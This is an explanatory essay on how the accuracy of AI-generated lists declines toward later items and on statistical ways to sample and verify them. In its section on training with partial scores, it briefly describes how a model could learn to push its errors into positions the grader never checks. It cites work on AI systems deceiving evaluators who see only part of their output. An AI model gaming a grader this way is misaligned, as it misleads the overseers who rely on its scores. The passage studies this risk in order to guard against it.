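Correcting the confidence separately for each block of positions can break such ties. In the list where the model states 80% for all ten birds, suppose that items in earlier lists were 100% correct in the first half and 60% correct in the second. Replacing the stated 80% with these figures raises the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.81 if both wrong birds are in the second half. If the wrong birds are first and second in the list, it lowers the AUROC to 0.19, which is worse than guessing.

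A new topic can cause this kind of failure. Suppose the developer built the table from countries with hundreds of breeding birds, then used it for a topic with only 15 true answers. Everything after item 15 would be wrong, but the table would still give those items a 30% to 86% chance of being right. On a topic where the model is unusually accurate, the table would underestimate the chance that the last items are right. Amit and colleagues fitted their corrections separately for each model, task and type of prompt, so their results don't show how well a correction works on new material.

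### Asking about each item separately

A user can also ask the model about each item in a new conversation, where earlier errors can't influence the answer. Chain-of-Verification, a method from 2023, made this a standard procedure. The model writes a draft, turns its claims into questions, answers the questions without seeing the draft, and then revises the draft.

The method fails if the model is wrong both times, which often happened with the small models that ul Islam and colleagues tested.

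Simple yes-or-no questions can miss even more errors. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) asked older models whether single sentences contained false information. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered directly and 58.2% when it reasoned first. GPT-4 Turbo did about the same, and Llama 3.1 70B improved from 52.4% to 68.5% with reasoning.

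When GPT-3.5 Turbo used reasoning, about 84% of the sentences it flagged were false. That figure is high partly because half the sentences in the test were false. The model also flagged about 11% of the true sentences. In a list of forty items with eight errors, a model with the same rates would flag about five wrong items and four right ones, so only about 56% of the flagged items would be wrong.

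The false sentences in this test were also artificial. Kadotani and colleagues had each model change one fact in a true sentence, then checked whether the model would make the same mistake by itself when filling in the missing word. It did so for 3.17% of the sentences, compared with 0.775% expected by chance. This is weak support for their view that the sentences resemble the model's natural errors.

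Asking the model separate questions seems to work less well for obscure facts, which are common late in a list. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more errors about subjects with more Wikipedia page views. It caught over 80% of errors about geography and companies but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. Vazhentsev and colleagues had more encouraging results for rare subjects, where asking the model was much more useful than using the probability of the claim's wording.

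In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, three small models ranked claims at least as well when they also saw where each claim came from as when they saw the claims alone. A claim such as "the album came out in 1999" is hard to judge without knowing which album it refers to. A question about a bird should therefore include the whole claim, that the bird breeds in Iceland, but needn't include the other thirty-nine birds in the list.

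### Counting how often an item recurs

Another approach is to request the same list several times, each in a new conversation, and count how often each item appears. If a bird appears in nine lists out of ten, its recurrence is 90%. This works with any chatbot because it doesn't require token probabilities or access to the model's internal activity.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* measured confidence in a claim by the share of new answers that supported it. When it counted only the answers that supported or contradicted the claim, the AUROC for Llama 3 8B on biographies fell from 0.831 to 0.642. A claim's absence from other answers was evidently a useful sign of error, even when none of them contradicted it.

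However, a correct item can be missing from a list because the list has no room for it. If a model is equally likely to produce any of 100 suitable birds and lists 40 each time, each bird will appear in about 40% of the lists, even though all 100 are correct. Recurrence therefore reflects how readily the model produces an item as well as whether the item is correct. Famous items recur often and usually come early, so position may add little information about errors once recurrence is known.

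A falsehood that the model has learned well can recur as often as a true item. Suppose many websites wrongly say that a certain bird breeds in Iceland, and the model includes it in 90% of its lists of birds that breed there. Generating more lists will only confirm that rate, because they all come from the same training and so aren't independent evidence. The vision-language models that Zheng and colleagues tested also repeated most of their invented objects across descriptions of the same picture.

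*DECK* (2026) calls a repeated misconception of this kind "Entrenched". It proposes sorting the claims in a long answer by how consistently the model repeats them and how confident it is in them, but it tests this method only on short answers. Asking the model about an entrenched claim in a separate question probably won't reveal the error, since the model is likely to repeat the same falsehood.

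Combining recurrence with the model's own rating still helps detect other errors. For Llama 3 8B, the combination raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 0.852 on biographies and from 0.820 to 0.883 on WildHallu. The gain was larger on WildHallu, where the rating alone was almost as good as recurrence alone. The user needs a source other than the model to catch a misconception that both signals miss.

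## What a check of the first few items can show

Checking every item against another source takes a long time, so many users will check only part of a list, and the top is the obvious place to start. The more steeply accuracy falls down the list, the more such a check overstates the accuracy of the whole list.

### A constructed list of 100 items

Suppose a model writes a list of 100 items with 18 errors spread over four blocks of 25 items, and the errors fall at random within each block.

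| Items | Errors | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 1 | 96% |
| 26–50 | 2 | 92% |
| 51–75 | 5 | 80% |
| 76–100 | 10 | 60% |
| Whole list | 18 | 82% |

These figures are invented, and the decline is much steeper than the one Yang and colleagues measured in summaries.

If the first block of 25 items contains only one error, a user who checks the first ten items will miss it if it is among the other 15. The chance of that is 15/25, or 60%.

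Now suppose the user draws ten items at random from the whole list. The first is correct with a probability of 82/100. If it is, 81 of the remaining 99 items are correct, and so on. The chance that all ten are correct is

$$\frac{82}{100}\times\frac{81}{99}\times\dots\times\frac{73}{91}\approx 12\%$$

The last ten items belong to a block with 15 correct items and 10 wrong ones, so the chance that they are all correct is

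$$\frac{15}{25}\times\frac{14}{24}\times\dots\times\frac{6}{16}\approx 0.1\%$$

All three checks take the same amount of work. The random check is imprecise. About 80% of the time it finds one, two or three errors, which gives an estimated error rate of 10%, 20% or 30%. But on average it finds 1.8 errors in ten items, which matches the true rate of 18%. The first ten items contain 0.4 errors on average, which gives an estimate of only 4%.

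### Why a longer check from the top doesn't fix the bias

Checking more items from the top reduces the role of luck, but the list will still look more accurate than it is until the user has checked nearly all of it.

| Items checked from the top | Errors found | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 4% |
| 50 | 3 | 6% |
| 75 | 8 | 11% |
| 100 | 18 | 18% |

A longer check can also make the user more confident in the wrong figure. For a random sample of 50 items with three errors, the usual 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1% to 17%. A user who applied this interval to the first 50 items would rule out the true rate. A random sample of only 25 items would contain 4.5 errors on average and would have no errors only 0.3% of the time.

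Checking only the end of the list has the opposite bias. The last ten items contain four errors on average, so the user would estimate the error rate at 40% and might discard the list, even though 94% of the first 50 items are correct.

Auditors face the same problem when they test part of a company's accounts. Under the Irish regulator IAASA's standard on audit sampling, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), a block of neighbouring entries is rarely a sound basis for conclusions about the whole, because neighbouring entries tend to resemble each other and differ from entries elsewhere. Auditors who divide the accounts into groups can also apply each group's results only to that group. By that rule, ten correct items at the top of the constructed list would support a conclusion only about the first of its four blocks.

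### When accuracy stays level

If the same 18 errors are spread at random over all 100 positions, the first ten items, the last ten and a random ten each have a 12% chance of being all correct, so it no longer matters which ten the user checks.

A user can't tell from checking the top of a list which kind of list they have. The table gives the chance that all ten checked items are correct for the constructed list and for two lists whose accuracy is the same throughout, one with 18 errors and one with four.

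| Items checked | Falling accuracy, 18 errors | Level accuracy, 18 errors | Level accuracy, 4 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten | 60% | 12% | 65% |
| Random ten | 12% | 12% | 65% |
| Last ten | 0.1% | 12% | 65% |

The first ten items are nearly as likely to all be correct in the constructed list as in a list with fewer than a quarter of its errors. If a user thinks they are equally likely to have either list, finding that the first ten items are correct lowers the chance that they have the worse one only from 50% to 48%. Finding that ten random items are correct lowers it to 16%.

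### Which items people check

Most people say they check AI answers at least sometimes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to a question about checking, 75% said they did so at least sometimes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified answers, 51% said selectively and 11% said never. Another survey, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), found that people did not check consistently or systematically.

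Records of what people do suggest that they check less. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people short chatbot answers with one or five citations. People hovered over a citation to see its address in only 193 of 1,976 answers, about 10%. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references in every system, yet mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

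In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied a much larger set of real conversations and found that 28.7% of 368,644 replies to checkable answers questioned or disputed the answer, including replies that only asked the model whether it was sure. None of these records show whether people looked a fact up in another browser tab, so the gap between what people say and what they do may be smaller than it seems.

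When people check selectively, they often choose what looks wrong. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% said they checked results that seemed suspicious, absurd or contrary to what they knew. Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* also mentioned how much was at stake and how little they knew about the subject. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) studied 22 people checking articles about data, not AI answers, and found that seven began by scanning for claims with numbers, superlatives or comparisons.

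Checking suspicious items may find more errors than checking random ones, but it reveals little about the items that looked fine. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who check only what looks suspicious may check nothing when all of an answer's errors are hard to spot. For example, a reader would notice a penguin in a list of birds that breed in Iceland, but not a duck that breeds only in Norway.

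### Whether attention falls down a list

No published study seems to record how often people verify items at each position in an AI-written list. The closest evidence is about reading. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used webcams and mouse movements to follow 59 people as they read chatbot answers. On average, people gave more attention to the early part of an answer. With short answers they soon reached the end and went back over the text, but with longer ones they spent more of their time on the early part. Individuals varied a great deal, and some read steadily to the end while others barely read the answer.

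de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, found a similar pattern among 300 people whom they paid to choose the more helpful of two chatbot responses. The text was blurred until the reader moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could see which words people skipped. The skipped words clustered near the ends of the responses, especially the rejected ones, although the responses averaged only about 140 words. People may have stopped because they had already made up their minds, which is reasonable when choosing between two responses but risky when looking for errors.

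Careful checkers may also get worse as they go on. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) examined the checking of long AI-written research reports, some with hundreds of claims. In a pilot, checkers stayed focused on the first several claims but then did worse. The paper gives no figures for this decline. In the main study, specialists with PhD-level knowledge judged claims from reports in their own fields. Without help, they correctly judged only 60.8% of the claims whose correct verdict the researchers already knew.

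If checkers miss more errors late in a list, even a complete check from top to bottom will make the later items seem more accurate than they are. Studies that rely on human checkers may then underestimate how much accuracy falls toward the end. Checking the items in random order would prevent this, because fatigue would affect early and late items equally.

### Whether early correct items raise trust in later ones

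Good results seem to make people trust an AI system more the next time. Some respondents to the survey by Kelley and colleagues said they checked answers at first but stopped as they came to trust the system. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people made a series of predictions with advice from an AI system. Seeing the outcome of one prediction tended to make them follow the advice more on the next.

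*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) cites earlier work in which first impressions affected how much people relied on a system, and notes that few studies had looked at the order in which people see a system's outputs. These studies concern separate tasks, so they don't show what happens within a list, where the user can see every item at once.

Trusting the rest of a list after several correct items is sensible if accuracy stays the same down the list, but leads the user to stop checking too early if accuracy falls. In the constructed list, someone who starts at the top and stops after five correct items in a row would stop at item 5 in 80% of cases, before reaching any of the 18 errors.

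### Graders that see only part of an answer

Researchers and developers often use people or language models to grade large numbers of answers. A grader that sees only the first 50 items of the constructed list will score it at 94% instead of 82%, and one that sees only the first 25 will score it at 96%.

A length limit can cause this. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a language model judged answers about Indian financial regulation, but the software had cut each answer to 500 characters and each reference answer to 300. When the model judged the 449 affected cases again with the full text, it changed 33 verdicts to incorrect and 19 to correct, so the cuts had raised measured accuracy in these cases by about three percentage points. The changes went both ways partly because the removed text can contain the correct answer as well as errors.

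*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) gave an automated reviewer only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, to stay within a provider's usage limit. The same cutoff would underestimate the accuracy of a list whose later items are less accurate.

A grader can also receive the whole answer and still base its verdict on a small part of it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used GPT-4o as a grader, with instructions to consider the entire answer but mark it correct if any part agreed with the reference. This rule suits questions with one answer, and GPT-4o agreed with two human raters 90% and 86% of the time. But under the same rule, a list of forty birds could pass with only one correct entry.

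Language models that judge a whole text don't consistently favour the beginning. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that material inserted at the start of a chain of reasoning affected the verdict more than the same kind of material inserted at the end. But in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), models that searched financial documents for errors did best in the last third and worst in the middle.

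A long answer may also get an inflated score for reasons unrelated to position. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes an answer of about 14,000 tokens that a model scored at 8.85 and people scored at 5.37. The model had confused two technologies with similar names.

### Training on partial scores

Developers also use such scores to train models, by making high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the score for a list is the share of correct items among the first $m$:

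$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} c_k$$

Here $c_k$ is 1 if item $k$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Items after item $m$ don't affect the score. If $m$ is 50, correcting all 15 errors in the second half of the constructed list would leave the score at 94%. But swapping the three errors in the first half with correct items from the second half would raise the score to 100%, even though the list would still have 18 errors. Training on this score could therefore make the position effect stronger without making the model more accurate.

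The theoretical analysis in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) supports part of this argument. It examines training on feedback from people who see only part of what a system does. If the training method is designed as if they see everything, it can favour behaviour that makes the system's performance look better than it is. The paper recommends letting evaluators see everything where possible.

Later items could still improve if the graded part teaches the model a general habit, such as leaving out guesses. Nobody seems to have tested how partial grading changes accuracy by position. Researchers could train one copy of a model on scores for the first half of each list and another on scores for a random half, then compare how accuracy varies with position in the two models' lists.

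A random half would also make it harder for training to favour lists that only move their errors to items that won't be checked. Auditors avoid predictable checks for a similar reason. Under the Irish standard, auditors who pick entries without a formal method should not always choose, or always avoid, the first or last entries on a page. Under *AS 2301*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, auditors should vary their tests unpredictably from year to year, for instance by including items they would normally leave out. This is partly to guard against fraud, since an employee who knows which entries the auditors test can put false ones elsewhere.

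When a user checks the first few items in a single answer, the main problem is that they are a biased sample, since the model has no information about which items the user will check. In training, a predictable check can also change where the errors fall, because the model adapts to whatever raises its score.

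## How to choose which items to verify

A user who has time to check 20 items in a list of 100 may want to estimate what share of the list is wrong, to decide whether to use it, or may want to find and correct as many errors as possible. The estimate requires a sample that represents the whole list. To find the most errors, the user should check the items most likely to be wrong.

The table compares several ways to choose 20 items to check from the constructed list, whose four blocks of 25 items contain 1, 2, 5 and 10 errors. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate of 18%.

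| Items checked | Errors found on average | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 0.8 | biased (4% on average) |
| Random 20 | 3.6 | 8.6 points |
| Every fifth item | 3.6 | 8.0 points |
| Five random items per block | 3.6 | 8.0 points |
| 3, 4, 6 and 7 random items from the four blocks | 4.4 | 7.6 points |
| 2, 2, 2 and 14 random items from the four blocks | 6.2 | 9.8 points |
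| Last 20 | 8.0 | biased (40% on average) |

Using position improves the estimate only slightly. A simple random sample would need about 26 checks to match the most precise design in the table. Position helps much more in finding errors, since the last 20 items contain more than twice as many errors as a random 20 do.

These standard errors are slightly too large because the user has already checked a fifth of the list and no longer has to estimate the errors in that part. A finite-population correction reduces the standard errors from 8.6, 8.0 and 7.6 to 7.7, 7.3 and 6.8.

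### Samples that represent the whole list

For a simple random sample, the user numbers the items, has a spreadsheet draw 20 different numbers, checks those items and divides the number of errors by 20. With a true error rate $p$ and $n$ checks, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The user doesn't have to guess where the errors are, but the sample may cover the list unevenly. On average five of the 20 items come from the last block, though three or seven would not be unusual and would shift the estimate.

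Picking items that look typical does not reliably avoid this. In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, Neyman (1934) examined a sample of 29 out of 214 Italian census districts, which the statisticians Gini and Galvani had chosen so that their averages matched the country's. He showed that estimates from such a sample are generally biased unless the matched characteristics relate to the unknown quantity in a particular way, an assumption that a random sample does not need.

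Another method is to take every $k$-th item from a random start. For 20 items out of 100, $k$ is 5, and starting at item 3 selects items 3, 8, 13 and so on up to 98. This always takes five items from each block. It fails when the errors follow a cycle that matches the step. Suppose a model lists 20 bird families with five species each, and the last species is wrong in 18 of them. Starting at item 5 catches all 18 errors and gives an estimated error rate of 90%, while the other four starts catch none and give 0%. The five estimates average to the true rate of 18%, but each is far from it. Such cycles are plausible because models tend to list related items in runs, as Leckie and colleagues found with animals.

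A *stratified sample* avoids both problems by drawing separately and at random from each block. If block $h$ has $N_h$ of the list's $N$ items and the user finds a share $\hat p_h$ of its checked items to be wrong, then

$$\hat p = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\sum_h \left(\frac{N_h}{N}\right)^2 \frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

Here $n_h$ is the number of checks in the block and $p_h$ is the block's true error rate. Blocks can also group items by the model's confidence, or by both confidence and position. Too many blocks leave too few checks in each. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on human ratings of chatbot answers. In one case, 100 checks had to cover 40 groups, so 30 groups got only two checks each. Using 20 groups gave a better estimate.

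### Unequal numbers of checks

Neyman also worked out how to divide a fixed number of checks among blocks so as to make the standard error as small as possible. For right-or-wrong items, the rule is

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}}{\sum_j N_j\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

In the constructed list, the square roots are 0.20, 0.27, 0.40 and 0.49, which gives about 3, 4, 6 and 7 checks. The rule assigns more checks to blocks where it is harder to predict whether an item is wrong. If nearly every item in a block is wrong, a few checks are enough to show it, so a block with a 95% error rate gets fewer checks than one with a 50% error rate.

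With unequal numbers of checks, the user can no longer just count errors. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, provided the general solution, which weights each observation by one over its probability of selection. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that the procedure selects item $i$, then

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{errors found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

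When every item has the same chance of selection, this estimate is the ordinary sample average, as the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* explains. In the 3, 4, 6 and 7 design, an item in the first block has a 3/25 chance of selection, so an error there counts as 8.3 errors. An error in the last block counts as 3.6. If the user finds one error in the third block and three in the last, the weighted estimate is 15%, while a plain count gives 4 out of 20, or 20%. Over many samples, the plain count would average 22% instead of 18%.

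The same formula works when each item has its own probability of selection, based for example on the model's confidence in it. Very small probabilities can make the estimate unreliable. A wrong item with a 2% chance of selection adds 50 errors to the estimate if the user draws it and none otherwise. An item with no chance of selection can't affect the estimate at all. With a minimum probability of, say, 10%, no wrong item can add more than ten errors.

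### When the guess about the position curve is wrong

The best allocation depends on error rates the user doesn't know yet. A wrong guess about those rates makes the estimate less precise, but doesn't bias it if the weights match the probabilities the user used.

If a user believes that early items are riskier and checks 7, 6, 4 and 3 items in the four blocks, the standard error rises to 9.3 points, worse than for a simple random sample. The weighted estimate still averages 18%, but without weights it would average about 14%. If accuracy is actually level and the user checks 3, 4, 6 and 7 items, the standard error is 9.1 points instead of 8.6. A milder split of 4, 5, 5 and 6 loses very little precision in either case, with standard errors of 7.8 points for the constructed list and 8.7 for a level one.

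Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment could do worse than sampling each group in proportion to its size, and he recommended proportional sampling when little is known. Liu and colleagues tested an adjustment on 19 question-answering systems, using 1,000 answers from each. People had already judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. They hid these judgements and used an automatic checker's scores to divide 250 human checks among ten groups of answers. Compared with proportional sampling, this reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) for 13 of the 19 systems. The change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

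The increase came from the checker's overconfidence. It rated the answers in its top-scoring group as almost certain to be supported, so the rule cut that group's checks from 25 to five. But people had judged only 77% of those answers to be supported. Making the scores less extreme before dividing the checks reduced the error in 20 of 27 tests, and making them more extreme increased it in 26. Token probabilities could mislead a user in the same way, because they often stay high late in an answer even as accuracy falls.

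### Searching for errors

A user can find the most errors by starting with the items most likely to be wrong. In the constructed list, correcting the errors in the last 20 items leaves ten errors on average, compared with 14.4 after correcting those in 20 random items. A user with time to check 50 items could cover the second half of the list and find 15 of the 18 errors.

Such a search reveals little about the rest of the list. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that software that looks for mislabelled data helps people correct a dataset, but the errors it finds are a biased guide to the overall error rate. A user who checks only the end of every list would also miss a popular misconception that the model repeats near the top.

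The design with 2, 2, 2 and 14 checks is a compromise. It finds 6.2 errors on average, and with the right weights it still gives an unbiased estimate, although a less precise one.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. The user can multiply each item's chance of being wrong by the harm that error would do, and check the items with the highest products first. In a list of drug doses, an early item with a 5% chance of being wrong and a harm rating of 10 has a product of 0.5, while a late item with a 40% chance and a harm rating of 1 has a product of 0.4, so the user should check the early item first. To estimate the total harm in the list instead of the error rate, the user replaces each error in the weighted sum with its harm rating and doesn't divide by $N$.

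Checking time matters too, since obscure items often take longer to look up. If an item in the last block takes 15 minutes to check and one in the third block takes five, an hour of checking finds 1.6 errors in the last block and 2.4 in the third. Checking time calls for a smaller adjustment when the goal is to estimate the error rate. According to GUS's *Neyman allocation*, an entry in the Polish statistics office's glossary, the number of checks in a block should be inversely proportional to the square root of the time each one takes. If checks in one block take four times as long, that block gets half as many as it otherwise would.

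### What a small or clean check proves

Twenty checks give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If a user finds three errors in 20 random items from a list of 100, the estimate is 15%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 35%. The simpler formula in many textbooks would give about −1% to 31%, and Klie and colleagues advise against it because it works badly for small error rates. They also show that in a dataset of 1,000 items with a 5% error rate, doubling the checks from 100 to 200 only narrows the margin of error from about 4 percentage points to 2.75.

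When every checked item is correct, the estimate is zero, but the true rate may be well above that. In a very long list, the 95% upper limit after $n$ correct random checks is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This limit is roughly $3/n$ when $n$ is large. In a list of 100, it is somewhat lower because the checked items are a sizeable part of the list.

| Random checks, all correct | Upper limit in a very long list | Upper limit in a list of 100 |
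|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 44 errors |
| 10 | 26% | 24 errors |
| 20 | 14% | 12 errors |
| 50 | 6% | 4 errors |

If the true rate were above the limit, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. In the constructed list, which has 18 errors, 20 randomly chosen items would all be correct only 1.2% of the time. The limit holds only for a random sample, not for items from the top of the list.

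It takes far more checks to show that a list has no errors at all. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate the chance that a text is free of errors after a clean check. Suppose the text has $N$ claims and either no errors or exactly $f$, and the user checks $n$ of the claims at random. If $g$ is the chance, before the check, that the text is free of errors, then

$$P(\text{no errors} \mid \text{all correct}) = \frac{g}{g + (1-g)\,q}, \qquad q = \binom{N-f}{n}\bigg/\binom{N}{n}$$

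Here $q$ is the chance that the check misses every error. If a text is equally likely to contain no errors or two errors, finding five claims correct raises the chance that it is error-free to 82% when it has ten claims, but only to 53% when it has 80. Reaching 80% requires checking five claims out of ten or 40 out of 80. Adding true claims to a text with two errors therefore makes it more likely to pass the check and makes passing less informative.

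Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures with texts they assembled from claims with known labels. The agreement is unsurprising, because they drew the checks at random and assumed that the checker never made a mistake. The assumption of exactly two errors matters more. If the error rate is constant instead, so that longer texts contain more errors, five checks remain almost as informative. With errors in 20% of claims, the chance falls only from 82% to 76% as the text grows from ten claims to 80.

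### Stopping early

A user can save effort by checking items one at a time and stopping once the answer is clear. The easiest way to do this is to shuffle the item numbers once and work down the shuffled list, because the items checked so far are then always a random sample.

The user should choose the stopping rule before starting to check. For a list of 100, the rule might be to reject the list at the second error and accept it if 20 random checks find at most one. This rule accepts 82% of lists with four errors and 8% of lists with 18. Stopping at the second error reduces the average number of checks for a list with 18 errors from 20 to about ten. A user who instead accepts the list as soon as it looks good might stop after five correct items, but even in a list with 18 errors, the first five random items are all correct 36% of the time.

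Klie and colleagues tested more formal rules of this kind, which came from factory inspection, on two datasets with known errors. One plan treated a 2% error rate as acceptable and 5% as unacceptable. In a dataset where 6.4% of sentences contained errors, a fixed sample needed 278 checks, while the sequential version needed about 98. In a set of film reviews with a 2.0% error rate, the fixed sample needed 305 and the sequential version 155. Under a stricter plan, 2.0% fell between the acceptable and unacceptable rates, and the sequential version needed only about a third fewer checks than the fixed sample.

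A sequential rule also needs a maximum number of checks. Without one, the film reviews required an average of 620 checks under the first plan, about twice as many as the fixed sample. Klie and colleagues recommend stopping when the number of checks reaches the size of the fixed sample, then using the fixed sample's rule to decide.

An ordinary confidence interval isn't valid if the user decides when to stop checking based on the results so far. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) provides intervals for finite sets, such as a list, that stay valid whenever the user stops. These intervals are wider than those for a sample size fixed in advance, so they are useful mainly to someone who needs to decide along the way whether to keep checking.

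Similar problems arise when early results determine where the user checks next. Liu and colleagues used about a fifth of their human checks as a pilot to decide how to divide the rest, then pooled all the results. Across the 19 systems, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 75% to 91%. Random variation in the pilot affected both the estimate and the number of later checks.

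### Combining a model's judgements with human checks

A language model can judge all 100 items at little cost, but nobody should treat its verdicts as 100 checks. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that using predicted labels as if they were real observations leads to too many false findings. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small number of human checks to correct the model's average. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the model marks item $i$ as wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ be the human verdict on the same scale. For $n$ randomly chosen human checks,

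$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{checked}} (y_i - f_i)$$

The second term measures the average error in the model's verdicts and corrects for it. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1970s. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the modern name, also acknowledges the connection.

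How much the method helps depends on the judge's accuracy. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini's verdicts with human labels on 1,853 answers to questions about common misconceptions. The model missed 0.5% of the wrong answers and marked 8.5% of the right ones as wrong. At those rates, it would flag about 25 items in the constructed list, which has 18 errors. Correcting the estimate with 20 random human checks would bring its average to 18%, with a standard error of about 5.7 points instead of 8.6. This is a bigger improvement than any allocation by position provides.

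A weaker judge can make the estimate worse. When GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoned first in the test by Kadotani and colleagues, it caught 58% of false sentences and flagged 11% of true ones. At those rates, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 9.1 points, so the user would do better to ignore the model. The remedy is to give its verdicts less weight:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{checked}} y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{checked}} f_i\right)$$

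A weight of $\lambda = 1$ gives the earlier formula, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the judge is biased. The best weight for this weak judge is about 0.44, which reduces the standard error to 7.6 points, but 20 checks are too few to estimate it reliably. A judge that hardly agrees with people also helps little. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only marginal improvement when a model's preferences correlated weakly with human ones.

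The judge may also be less reliable on obscure late items than on famous early ones. One correction for the whole list still gives an unbiased overall rate, but it can distort the position curve. Mozer describes the same problem in experiments that compare two groups. If the model's average error differs between the groups, a shared correction leaves all of that difference in the result, however many human labels the researcher collects. Calculating a separate correction for each group, or here for each block of positions, solves the problem.

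*Active evaluation* sends human checkers the items on which the model's verdict is least certain. For example, *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) chooses among several models of different cost, then samples items for human labeling in proportion to the remaining uncertainty. The results then need weights to account for the items' unequal chances of selection.

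The comparison by Liu and colleagues suggests that simpler methods capture most of the benefit. One active method beat its own uniform-sampling version for 18 of the 19 question-answering systems, but it beat proportional sampling within groups of similar scores for only four. With ten such groups, even the best possible fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. These results concern whether cited evidence supports an answer, which is close to factual checking. Nobody seems to have used these methods to estimate accuracy by position within lists.

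All of these methods also rely on the human verdict being correct. For *HalluHard* (2026), two people judged more than 120 claims from chatbot answers and agreed on about 93%. If a checker misjudges 5% of the correct items and 5% of the incorrect ones, the constructed list will seem to have a 21% error rate instead of 18%, and no sampling design can correct that.

### Learning the curve from many lists

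A single list is too short to estimate its position curve reliably. With five checks in the last block of the constructed list, the estimated error rate for that block has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Someone who receives many similar lists, such as a developer or a frequent user, can pool the results. Checking two items per block in each of 50 lists gives 100 checks per block, which reduces the standard error to about 5 points in the last block and 2 in the first.

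It is usually better to check a few items in many lists than many items in a few, because errors tend to cluster within a list. If the correlation between items in the same block of a list is 0.1, checking $m$ items in that block of each list increases the variance by a factor of $1 + 0.1(m-1)$. A hundred checks, two in each of 50 lists, then give about as much information as 91 independent checks, compared with only about 29 if the hundred checks cover whole blocks in four lists. Neyman gave similar advice on censuses, preferring 3,000 small units to 30 large ones.

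However, checking several related items together can save time because the checker already has the right sources open. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes a compromise from research on large databases of facts, in which people check a limited number of facts from each randomly chosen cluster. In 2023, Min and colleagues put the cost of human checking at $4 per biography of 26 to 41 facts, or about 10 to 15 cents per fact. At that price, 400 checks would cost $40 to $60.

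The user should keep lists of different lengths apart, so that a change in the mix of lists doesn't look like a decline. The curve can also go out of date because, as Mozer points out, providers often update their models without notice. Some random checks should therefore continue in every block.

Developers who compare models need to take extra care when dividing checks according to the automatic scores. In tests by Liu and colleagues, this method gave more precise estimates for most systems, but it identified the best system slightly less often than proportional sampling did (97.2% of the time, compared with 99.1%).

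### A procedure for one list and for many

For a single list:

1. Check everything if the list is short or if one error could do serious harm.
2. Otherwise, decide on the highest acceptable error rate, the number of checks and any stopping rule before looking at the items.
3. To judge the whole list, divide it into about four equal blocks and check the same number of random items in each, with at least two per block. Shuffle the chosen items across blocks so that tiredness doesn't affect the late ones most.
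4. To repair the list, start with the items that have the highest expected harm per minute of checking. Late items are a reasonable first guess when nothing else is known. Add two random items from each of the other blocks.
5. If the error rate is too high, check the remaining items or discard the list. If the errors are all in the last block, check the rest of that block or drop it.

For a stream of similar lists:

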